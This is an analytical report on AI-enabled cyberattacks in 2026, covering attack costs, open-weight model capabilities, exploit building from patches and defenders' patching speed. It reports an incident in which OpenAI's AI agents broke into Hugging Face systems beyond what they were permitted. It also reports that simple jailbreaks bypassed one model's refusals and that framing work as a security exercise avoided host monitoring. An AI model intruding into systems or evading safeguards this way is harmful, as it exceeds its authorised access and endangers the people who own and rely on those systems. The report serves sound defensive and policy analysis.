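The intrusion was not a criminal attack either, although it looked like one at first. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement before knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days after the public disclosure. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. No one had chosen Hugging Face as a target, demanded a ransom or tried to sell what the models had reached. Adrien Carreira, who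 helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It ran destructive commands to the company's cloud systems only as simulations.

A criminal would have no reason to be so careful, so the episode is a poor guide to how much damage an equally skilled deliberate attack would do. It also does not count towards the spread of attacks that the signatories forecast.

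## Cheaper attacks and who can obtain the models

By August 2026 the best AI models could carry out an entire attack on a weakly protected network. For attacks to become "far more widespread", as the signatories forecast, attackers must also be able to afford and obtain such models. Some press reports on the letter added that AI was making hacking cheaper and easier, which are separate claims that need different evidence.

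AI makes attacks cheaper if skilled attackers spend less on attacks they could already carry out, which lets them attack more targets. People worry most about AI making attacks easier, so that someone without the skill can carry them out too. That would also create new attackers whom the police have never heard of.

To show that attacks have become cheaper, a researcher would have skilled people carry out the same attack with and without a model, then compare the total costs, including the value of their time. To show that novices can now carry out attacks, the researcher would randomly give half of a group with no hacking skills a model and the other half only a search engine, then count how many in each half succeed. Most published tests measure a model working alone, so their results are relevant to both claims but don't settle either one.

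### Do models help people without the skill?

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a biology trial of roughly the right kind, compares novices who have AI models, novices who don't, human experts, and the models on their own. The models-only group matters because a model may do better alone than with a novice directing it, in which case the novice has contributed nothing.

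Comparable trials of cyberattacks from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. One of the closest studies, *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), is about defence and tests whether models help ordinary software developers repair flaws under time pressure. The researchers aimed to recruit 60 freelancers through the Upwork website and used a crossover design, in which each person works both with and without the model. They excluded anyone who failed both training exercises, so the participants were at least competent developers. A trial of novice attackers could use the same design, but this study doesn't show how much an attacker would gain, because repairing a flaw is a different task from exploiting one.

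According to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Amazon assessed the model's cyber risk through automated tests, including 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, and studies in which specialists worked alongside the model. Such studies can show whether a model saves specialists time, but not whether it enables a beginner to carry out an attack.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that the barrier to entry for hackers was falling, but it cited security evaluations of the model GLM-5.2 rather than of people using it. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training got a working exploit from Mythos Preview overnight, but their employer had built the model, and no comparison group tried the same thing without it.

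The skill of the person who starts an attack matters less if a model can finish it without help. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, with no human guidance. A novice running the same model could in principle do as well, but would first have to install it, connect it to its tools and place it inside the network, all of which the testers had done beforehand.

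AI-enabled attacks can take a lot of preparation. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of the research group Epoch AI set out to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They spent more than $100,000 on their attacks on the Firefox browser, including preliminary tests and experiments to build a realistic offline environment. Few unsophisticated hackers have that much money, although anyone who copied the set-up could avoid much of the expense. Present evidence makes it plausible that models let novices carry out attacks that used to be beyond them, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

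### What an attack costs

The evidence on cost is better, provided that the price of an attempt isn't mistaken for the price of a successful attack. If a run succeeds one time in four, an attacker needs four runs on average to get one success. In general:

expected cost per success = cost per run ÷ success rate

Both figures must come from the same model on the same task. The formula also assumes that the attacker can keep trying and that one failure doesn't make the next more likely.

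AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives prices for two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and for the older Anthropic models closest to them in ability.

| Model | Range run of 100 million tokens | Average task solved every time |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $46 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
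| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The last column compares Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. It uses only short tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt, so the price of an attempt is also the price of a success. These tasks are likely to be among the easier ones. GLM-5.2 completed them for 60% less than Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro for about a forty-fifth of the price of Opus 4.5. AISI calculated the figures from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

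The range prices cover a single attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts at The Last Ones, at about $85 each. If its success rate were above 26%, it would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of failing all ten, so a success would probably cost at least $330 ($85 ÷ 0.26), and possibly far more. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 for a little over half the price, but on average it stalled at step 11 of 32. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker Anthropic model.

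No model has both DeepSeek's cost of $1.19 per attempt and Kimi K3's success rate of one in ten, so the two figures can't be combined to put the cost of taking over a company network at $12.

For GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2's successor, the price and the success rate come from the same experiment. Ament and colleagues gave the model fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users, and it built web pages that could read a file from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions they tried, at about $1,000 in computing for each. If that is the price of one run, the expected cost per success is also about $1,000, because every run succeeded. But six successes are a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 61% would succeed all six times about one time in 20, and its expected cost per success would be about $1,650.

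The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Total research spending averages at least $17,000 for each of the six versions, though that average falls with every further attack because the attacker pays for the set-up only once. Ament and colleagues also spent around $100,000 on attacks against Chrome that all failed. With no successes to divide by, the formula can't estimate the cost of a successful attack, which could be slightly more than $100,000 or a hundred times as much.

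Closed models can now complete a harder attack at low cost. By the medians that Zorz reports, a run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, AISI's better-protected range, cost $168, and all 12 runs succeeded. That puts the cost per success near $168, or $215 if the true success rate is only 78%. However, AISI had switched off the safeguards, so ordinary customers could not buy the attack at that price. Newer models can also make attacks cheaper without a cut in token prices. Irregular found that Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same assumed price per token.

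### When a weaker model is the better buy

A cheaper model can be better value even if it fails more often, provided it sometimes finishes the task. At AISI's range prices, GLM-5.2 would need to succeed at least 54% as often as Opus 4.6 to be better value, and DeepSeek V4-Pro only 1.4% as often.

In August the security start-up XBOW argued that cheaper models had recently reached this threshold. According to CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026), mid-tier models had struggled with moderately complex tasks six months before, and now largely coped. XBOW's head of AI, Albert Ziegler, said that a cheap model given more time may overtake a frontier model. Half a year earlier, he said, an open-source model on a long task "would just get lost". If he is right, the success rate of cheaper models has risen from almost nothing to a level worth paying for.

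A larger search can also cost less per flaw found. CyberScoop describes an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents looked for flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately used 6.5 million tokens and found 21 flaws, while agents that shared information used 27 million and found 266. The tokens used per flaw fell from about 310,000 to about 100,000. CyberScoop doubts that many people could pay for research on this scale, but an attacker who could would find about three times as many flaws for the same money.

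### The costs that computing prices omit

AISI's ranges leave out getting into the network and staying undetected, which take a real attacker time and money. Someone must also sell the data or collect the ransom, which means negotiating with the victim, receiving and laundering the payment, and avoiding arrest. Models may help with some of this, but neither the $46 nor the $1,000 includes any of it.

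Suppose a ransomware gang spends $10,000 on an attack, including $2,000 for skilled work inside the victim's network. If a model can do that work for $100, the cost of the work falls by 95%, but the cost of the whole attack falls by only 19%, to $8,100.

The gain could be much larger if the gang is short of skilled people rather than money. A specialist who used to spend 20 hours on one network could supervise dozens of attacks at once. The studies support the claim that models have made part of an expert's work much cheaper, but they don't establish how much cheaper a whole criminal operation has become, because nobody has added up its other costs with and without AI.

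### Safeguards that nobody can enforce

Lower prices don't help an attacker if the developer refuses to serve them. OpenAI and Anthropic run their closed models on computers they control, so they can screen requests, interrupt answers, ban users and withdraw a model. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

With an open-weight model, these measures depend on whoever runs the copy, so an attacker running one privately can leave out the screening and logs. The model still has the refusals its developer trained into it, but AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often reverse them easily. People can also keep sharing copies. AISI therefore calls the release of a highly cyber-capable open-weight model "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

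In tests so far, the safeguards have done little to stop attack tasks, even before anyone removed them. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, then did them when asked again. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but testers at Irregular had similar results, with GLM-5.3 refusing none of their attack tasks.

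The remaining practical obstacle is the size of the models. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that takes up 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than any home computer has. Many users will rent the model from a hosting company, which can monitor and ban them. However, no provider, including Z.ai itself, stopped Ament and colleagues when they used GLM-5.3 in their Firefox attacks. They had described the work as a security exercise, and a criminal could make the same claim.

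### How far behind the open-weight models are

AISI measures the lag by finding the closed model that an open-weight model most resembles and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) matched Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a lag of four months. On the longer ranges, it resembled Opus 4.5 (November 2025), a lag of nearly seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

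The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. AISI treats its range result as weaker evidence than its short-task result, because it has fewer ranges than short tasks and can't tell whether a model stalls for lack of hacking skill or planning. It also thinks its tests slightly understate what open-weight models can do, since it didn't try to maximize their performance.

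If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one should match Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, between August and November. This fits the letter's "in the coming months". But AISI warned that its result was "not predictive" of whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI had measured how quickly open-weight models caught up with models from before those jumps.

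### Kimi K3 falls short

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and later published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* compares the model with GLM-5.2 and with the most cyber-capable American models, which the testers ran without their outer safeguards.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
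| ExploitBench, score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, ran its own code (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released models had done so before, all of them closed. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts in April, but with so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. Average progress is more informative, and Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is closer to Opus 4.6's 16 than to Mythos Preview's 22.

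The gap was much wider on exploits. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on any of the 41 tasks. This doesn't contradict the August-to-November estimate, since Kimi K3 came out in July, but it suggests that a single figure for the lag leaves out large differences between skills. An open-weight model can be five months behind at working through a weak network and further behind at building exploits.

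The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, could explain the gap. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for exploits, so the copied answers would include plenty of good programming but very little hacking. The accusation may or may not be true, but if the explanation is right, a developer could close the gap quickly by training its model directly on hacking.

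### GLM-5.3 arrives in August

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai considered the model capable enough to hold back its weights for two weeks of safety work, which made them due on 28 August, the day after the open letter. OpenAI, at least, had a particular model in mind when it published the letter. Its president, Greg Brockman, had responded to the launch of GLM-5.3 on 17 August by warning about open-weight models with strong cyber skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

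Later tests found a large improvement over GLM-5.2:

- Fasano and colleagues concluded on 29 September that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own. They had expected such models to spread, and wrote that "those models have now arrived".
- Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
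- Irregular had it attempt 13 simulated attacks with several stages, and it completed three of them at least once. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that this was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model.

The Firefox experiment is the most persuasive test because its target was current software that about 200 million people use. But the attack could only read a visitor's files, not take over the whole computer, and the model failed against Chrome.

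Irregular's work also gives a reason to discount some of the scores. In a separate test of finding planted flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3's memory of the original code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model sometimes compared the altered program with the version it remembered, a method that doesn't work on software it has never seen. Irregular has seen the same behavior in closed models, so this affects estimates of ability more than estimates of the lag. It is also little reassurance to anyone who runs open-source software, because an attacker can benefit from a model's memory too.

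It is less certain that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's combined cyber score. If those months are counted back from GLM-5.3's launch in August, the comparison is with models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. If they are counted back from 23 October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) used the phrase "6-7 months ago" for the gap in *The Epoch Brief*, the comparison is with models from late March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. Irregular saw the first signs of similar progress among closed models in GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

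The estimate from AISI's lag was therefore fairly accurate. An open-weight model that could build complete exploits appeared near the start of the predicted period, although it may not have matched Mythos Preview in everything. Early benchmark results from Moonshot suggest that Kimi K3.1 Pro might be even stronger at this kind of work. Ament and colleagues expected its weights to be released in early November.

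The closed models had meanwhile improved further, as their results on AISI's Zero Energy showed, but many targets are no better protected than The Last Ones.

### Who restricts access

Developers of closed models increasingly sell the same model to different customers on different terms. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that by September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all restricted their most cyber-capable configurations to a separate access tier. The vetted defenders in Anthropic's Project Glasswing have used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues.

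Some of these limits have tightened and others have loosened. In June OpenAI made its specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A developer that loosens the rules for vetted defenders has to rely more on its vetting.

Z.ai also began by limiting access to selected security partners, but only for two weeks. Baptista and Chen report that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and that it argued open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced tools for defence. It then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with them. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is stricter, but its conditions concern branding and companies that sell access to the model, so they would not hinder a criminal.

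The Hugging Face intrusion gives some support to Z.ai's argument for openness. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's models, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. The critic Papadatos replies in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Open weights clearly help a company with Hugging Face's engineers, but a hospital with two IT staff gets much less use out of them.

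Governments have concentrated on American closed models. American officials restricted Anthropic's Mythos models over cybersecurity concerns and later allowed a limited return, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. The United States also controls exports of the advanced chips that Chinese developers want, although Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to some anyway. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risk of certain closed frontier models before or around their release, but The Next Web reported that it did not yet cover open-weight models.

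## How fast flaws are attacked and how fast they are fixed

Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models, so restricting the closed models can at most give defenders some time, which the signatories call the "defenders' window". Whether that window is long enough depends on how quickly attackers can turn a flaw into a working attack, and on how quickly defenders can fix the flaw and install the fix on every affected machine.

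### One flaw from discovery to installation

CopyFail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that gives an ordinary user full control of a machine, was exploited within a day of becoming public. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), its discoverers allegedly had help from AI. The kernel's developers had already written a fix when the flaw was disclosed on 29 April 2026, but Ubuntu and many other versions of Linux had not yet released it to users. A researcher published a working exploit the same day. Just over 20 hours after the disclosure, CrowdStrike caught a group it links to Belarus using a slightly altered copy of the exploit at a Ukrainian government body. Many Linux users could not have patched in time because there was no update to install.

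A flaw normally goes through five stages, and AI does not speed them all up equally.

| Stage | What happens | Where AI saves defenders time | Where AI saves attackers time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Somebody finds the flaw | Searching the code | Searching the code |
| Disclosure | The finder checks the flaw and tells the maintainers privately | Sorting and drafting reports, though people still check many of them | Nowhere, as attackers skip this stage |
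| Fix | The maintainers correct the code and test it | Writing the correction | Nowhere, until the change is public |
| Release | The maintainers send out an update | Very little | Working out the flaw from the fix and building an exploit |
| Installation | Each operator updates their own systems | Very little where restarts and testing set the pace | Looking for systems without the update |

By convention, researchers publish the details of a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner. The delay is meant to let users update first. But attackers can learn from the fix by comparing the software before and after the update.

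### How quickly a model can exploit a fix

Working backwards from a fix to an exploit used to take weeks and require scarce specialists. The WannaCry worm spread around the world in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the fix for the flaw it used. Of 25 N-days (flaws already publicly known) that the security company Mandiant studied in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit.

In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, published on 8 June 2026, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much of that time models save. For Firefox, they gave each model the lines of code that Mozilla had changed and copies of the browser's JavaScript engine from before and after the fix. Microsoft keeps the Windows source code secret, so for Windows the models got only what an attacker could have had on the day of the update. The models had three tries at each flaw and no internet access,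 and Mythos Preview did best.

| Mythos Preview's results | Firefox | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws it could trigger | 14, in about three hours | 18, within six hours |
| Working exploits | 8, in about 12 hours | 8 |
| Computing cost of the exploits | not given | $15,700, or about $2,000 each |

The model finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour. If it had started when Mozilla made the fix for that flaw public, the exploit would have been ready 18 days before users could get the version of Firefox that contained the fix. Opus 4.8, a public model that the researchers ran without its safeguards, exploited two of the Firefox flaws and none of the Windows ones.

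These times are the best of three tries, so a typical attempt would be slower. The Firefox exploits worked on the JavaScript engine alone, without the rest of the browser's protections, and the Windows flaws are useful only to someone who already has an account on the machine. Xiao and colleagues write that a lone operator can now turn a month's worth of patches into exploits in an afternoon. That goes further than their results, since the model exploited fewer than half the fixes in either test and needed about 12 hours for Firefox. But an attacker needs only one good exploit, and by the autumn the open-weight GLM-5.3 was also building them from Firefox fixes.

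The Windows test also casts doubt on how organisations decide what to patch first. An IT department that postpones updates for flaws Microsoft considers unlikely to be exploited is relying on a forecast about human attackers. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one rated "unlikely".

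### What CrowdStrike's 48 hours counts

The most widely quoted figure on attack speed comes from CrowdStrike, one of the letter's signatories. SiliconANGLE wrote that in the first half of 2026, attackers used 88% of newly public exploit demonstrations within 48 hours of publication.

CrowdStrike's own claim is much narrower. It found that 88% of the exploitation it observed of flaws with a public demonstration took place within 48 hours of the demonstration's release. Suppose researchers publish demonstrations for 1,000 flaws and CrowdStrike sees attackers exploit 50 of those flaws, 44 of them within two days. The figure would be 88%, even though CrowdStrike saw no attacks on 95% of the flaws. The wording also leaves unclear whether CrowdStrike counted flaws or individual attacks. If it counted attacks, a few heavily attacked flaws could account for most of the total.

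CrowdStrike writes that the pattern predates the widespread use of frontier models in this work, so the figure does not measure what AI has done. The company expects the models to shorten the times further. Once an exploit has been demonstrated publicly, the hardest part of an attacker's job is done, so attackers could move within hours even before they had help from AI. Models matter more for flaws with a published fix and no published exploit, the situation Xiao and colleagues tested.

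Other counts differ widely on how quickly attackers exploit flaws. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 flaws exploited between late 2024 and mid-2026. Attackers targeted 36% of them within a day of publication and another 27% within the week. Heaton's *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (2026) uses the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws and reports a median of 272 days between publication and confirmed exploitation. For nearly half of the flaws, the gap was more than a year.

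Much of the difference comes from where each count ends. CrowdSec's ends at the first attack on any of its servers, whereas Heaton's ends when the flaw enters the catalogue, which may be long after attacks began. The catalogue dates only from 2021, so the delay looks especially long for flaws from before then. Defenders may still need to act on both counts, because some flaws need fixing within a day and those left unfixed from last year remain dangerous.

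### How long operators take to install a fix

Moody's, the credit-rating company, found that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers already exploit (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Organisations have the most reason to patch these flaws quickly, so the median for other flaws is unlikely to be much shorter.

Well-run automatic updates are far quicker. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of computers, and forces a restart on day 11. In the Firefox test, the median wait between a public fix and the release containing it was 19 days, and Mozilla has since moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly. Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox partly because it is close to the best case for defenders, but even there, a model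 that needs only hours to develop an attack could finish days before the fix is released.

### If defenders find flaws ten times faster

Faster discovery alone does not shorten the patch gap. Suppose a program contains 600 undiscovered flaws, its developers fix each one as soon as somebody finds it, and users always take 87 days (2.9 months) to install the fix. The number of public flaws still unpatched on a user's machine is then 2.9 times the number found each month.

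| | 10 flaws found a month | 100 flaws found a month |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find all 600 | five years | six months |
| Average time a flaw stays undiscovered | 30 months | 3 months |
| Public flaws open on a machine at one time | 29 | 290 |

With discovery ten times faster, users have ten times as many publicly known holes at once. To get back to 29 holes, they would have to install fixes in about nine days. But the whole problem is over in about nine months instead of just over five years.

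Whether that is a good trade depends on how well attackers can find hidden flaws themselves. If they can't, speeding up discovery mostly gives them more fixes to study. But if their models search as well as the defenders' models, 30 months is a very long time to leave a flaw in place. The signatories expect the second case, and if they are right, it is better to find the flaws quickly and accept a few dangerous months. Those months are dangerous mainly for people who install updates slowly, and these people have no say in how fast others find flaws.

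The example assumes that developers can write fixes as fast as models find flaws, which is optimistic for defenders. But it also overstates the work of installing those fixes, because one update can contain hundreds of them.

### Microsoft and the volunteers

Microsoft has come closest to keeping up. Qualys' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, September 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) counts 570 flaws fixed in July, 400 in August and 974 in September, then a monthly record for the company. By September Microsoft had released more patches in 2026 than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to The Stack's *Microsoft shatters Patch Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released* (2026). In October it fixed more than 1,400, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft attributes the surge to AI-assisted discovery, according to an article on Patch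 Tuesday that Fullerton College reposted.

Those numbers measure how many fixes Microsoft releases, not how many known flaws it has yet to fix or how many customers have installed the updates. Each release also gives attackers hundreds of changes to examine on the same day. Still, a company with its own engineers, code and update service has shown that it can increase its output of fixes several times over within a few months.

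Open-source software has fared much worse. Volunteers maintain much of it, and companies and governments build their own products on it. Anthropic has been scanning this software with Mythos Preview and other models, and it keeps a public ledger of what it reports. VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed on 2 November. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers without being marked as fixed. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they had received.

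The true figure is probably higher. Anthropic (2026) lists 5,087 reported flaws on its dashboard for the same date and 629 for which maintainers have released a fix, or about 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, explains that the 629 includes fixes by maintainers who never answered Anthropic's report, while VulnCheck counted only flaws labeled "fixed" in the ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also suggests a higher figure. It attributes 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, and maintainers usually publish such a record along with a fix.

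Even by the higher count, thousands of reports still have no fix. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives Anthropic's total in early September as 421 fixes, so maintainers added 208 in roughly two months. At that pace, they would need more than three years to clear the remaining 4,458 reports. Over the same two months, Anthropic's models flagged almost 12,000 new candidate flaws.

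A good part of that queue may need no fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check and warns that they may contain false positives. The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer tool, had assessed 25 such reports by early November. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. curl is an unusually well-checked program, but maintainers of other software have also rated flaws as less severe than Claude did. Where Garrity could compare the two ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way.

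Anthropic reports a better record, with 94.2% of findings confirmed as real. That rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed, about a sixth of the total. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it also counts duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix as true positives. Volunteer maintainers can therefore waste time on findings that Anthropic counts as true positives.

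Sorting the real flaws from the rest is slow because people do most of it. In May some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down so that they had time to write fixes. In October Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their own code and sort the results themselves, which moves that work from Anthropic's reviewers to the maintainers. curl has shortened its own process by accepting reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public since 26 October, which means attackers can read them too.

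Starting in January 2027, Anthropic also plans to give maintainers 30 days to fix serious flaws before it discloses them, instead of the usual 90, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter period makes sense if attackers can find the same flaws with their own models, but users will be exposed sooner if a maintainer misses the deadline.

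### The head start from Glasswing and Daybreak

Early access is the defenders' most obvious advantage. Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

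Anthropic's 22 May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives an initial count of more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs and considered 400 of them serious, and its team judged the false alarm rate better than that of human testers. It is harder to establish how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed, because Anthropic's ledger doesn't include repairs companies make to their own software. VulnCheck's harsh verdict on Glasswing therefore applies only to the open-source part, and the partners' part may have gone much better.

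OpenAI sells access in tiers. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model that found the Chrome flaws, is available only in the higher tier, Daybreak Red, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often*. OpenAI's subsidies for water utilities and local governments came only after the letter.

The head start was 143 days, from 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, to 28 August, when the weights of GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model reported to build complete exploits on its own, were due. Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious bug from Mythos Preview, and Moody's figure for installation is 87 days. For a typical organisation to have the fix in time, a flaw therefore had to reach its maintainer within the first 42 days, by about 19 May.

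Three days after that date, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. The calculation is rough because Moody's measured a different set of flaws, some partners had been using the model for weeks before April, and GLM-5.3 may be weaker than Mythos Preview. But a five-month lead is short if repairs take more than three months.

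Project Glasswing's named partners at launch included no hospital, utility or local government. That was reasonable if the aim was to fix widely used software at its source. Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, reports that Anthropic expanded the project in June, and in October it merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*, reports that experts still see repair as the bottleneck. An organisation that only runs other people's software gains little from finding a flaw in it, because it has to wait for the supplier to fix it.

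### The case that defenders gain in the end

Brockman, OpenAI's president, argues in *The Defender's Window*, an August essay, that AI may change the economics of security in favour of defenders, because the models that find old flaws can also rank and repair them. OpenAI is starting to train models to write more secure code, and he expects their mathematical skill to make it practical to prove that software has no flaws of a given kind. Xiao and colleagues also recommend reducing the number of bugs, for instance by moving critical components to programming languages that prevent memory errors. If that works, defenders will have fewer flaws to fix before attackers exploit them. But replacing old code takes years, and the letter warns of attacks within months.

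Brockman's example is his personal website. He asked an OpenAI model to check it, and in about 15 minutes the model found 13 issues, many of them probably harmless on their own. It then spent an hour fixing them and moved the site to a different host.

AISI had similar results on something more serious when it spent two weeks using several models to look for flaws in a test copy of its own research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that one model, using less than £150 of computing, found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data. AISI has since closed that route. The whole project used less than £1,000 of computing, though the staff's time cost more. When the models found flaws by reading the code, they exaggerated how serious many of them were, and only experienced engineers could pick out those that mattered.

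AISI had access to its own private code and settings, which attackers lack. This advantage matters less once a fix is public. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built as many exploits for Windows without the source code as it did for Firefox with it. The comparison is loose because the flaws were of different kinds, but keeping code secret evidently doesn't stop a good model from learning from a patch. Attackers have the code for open-source software from the start.

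### Where repair is fast and where it is "glacial"

Brockman could let a model rebuild his website in an hour because he owned all of it and nobody would suffer if it went down. Gallagher, the Viakoo executive who called the pace of repair in critical infrastructure "glacial", was talking about equipment that its operators don't fully own and that people would suffer without. Both are right about their own examples, and most systems fall between the two.

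Defenders have the clearest advantage in online services that one company writes and runs. Customers face no patch gap because the company installs the fix itself. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, compared with the 629 fixes it knows of in other people's open-source projects. The two totals cover different kinds of problems, but a company can require its staff to fix a flaw, which it can't do with the volunteers who maintain open-source projects.

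For browsers and other programs that update themselves, one fix protects millions of people within days or weeks, as the signatories hope. Models can now build an exploit before the update arrives, so users are exposed until it is installed, which takes no more effort from them than a restart.

Attackers are ahead for now in ordinary company networks. Companies are reluctant to restart some of their servers, and CrowdStrike notes that Linux machines running critical services often have old software versions for this reason. If an organisation takes 87 days to fix a flaw that attackers are already using, finding the flaw sooner with a model won't make the organisation safer. More staff and firmer deadlines could help it patch faster, so the signatories' advice is useful here.

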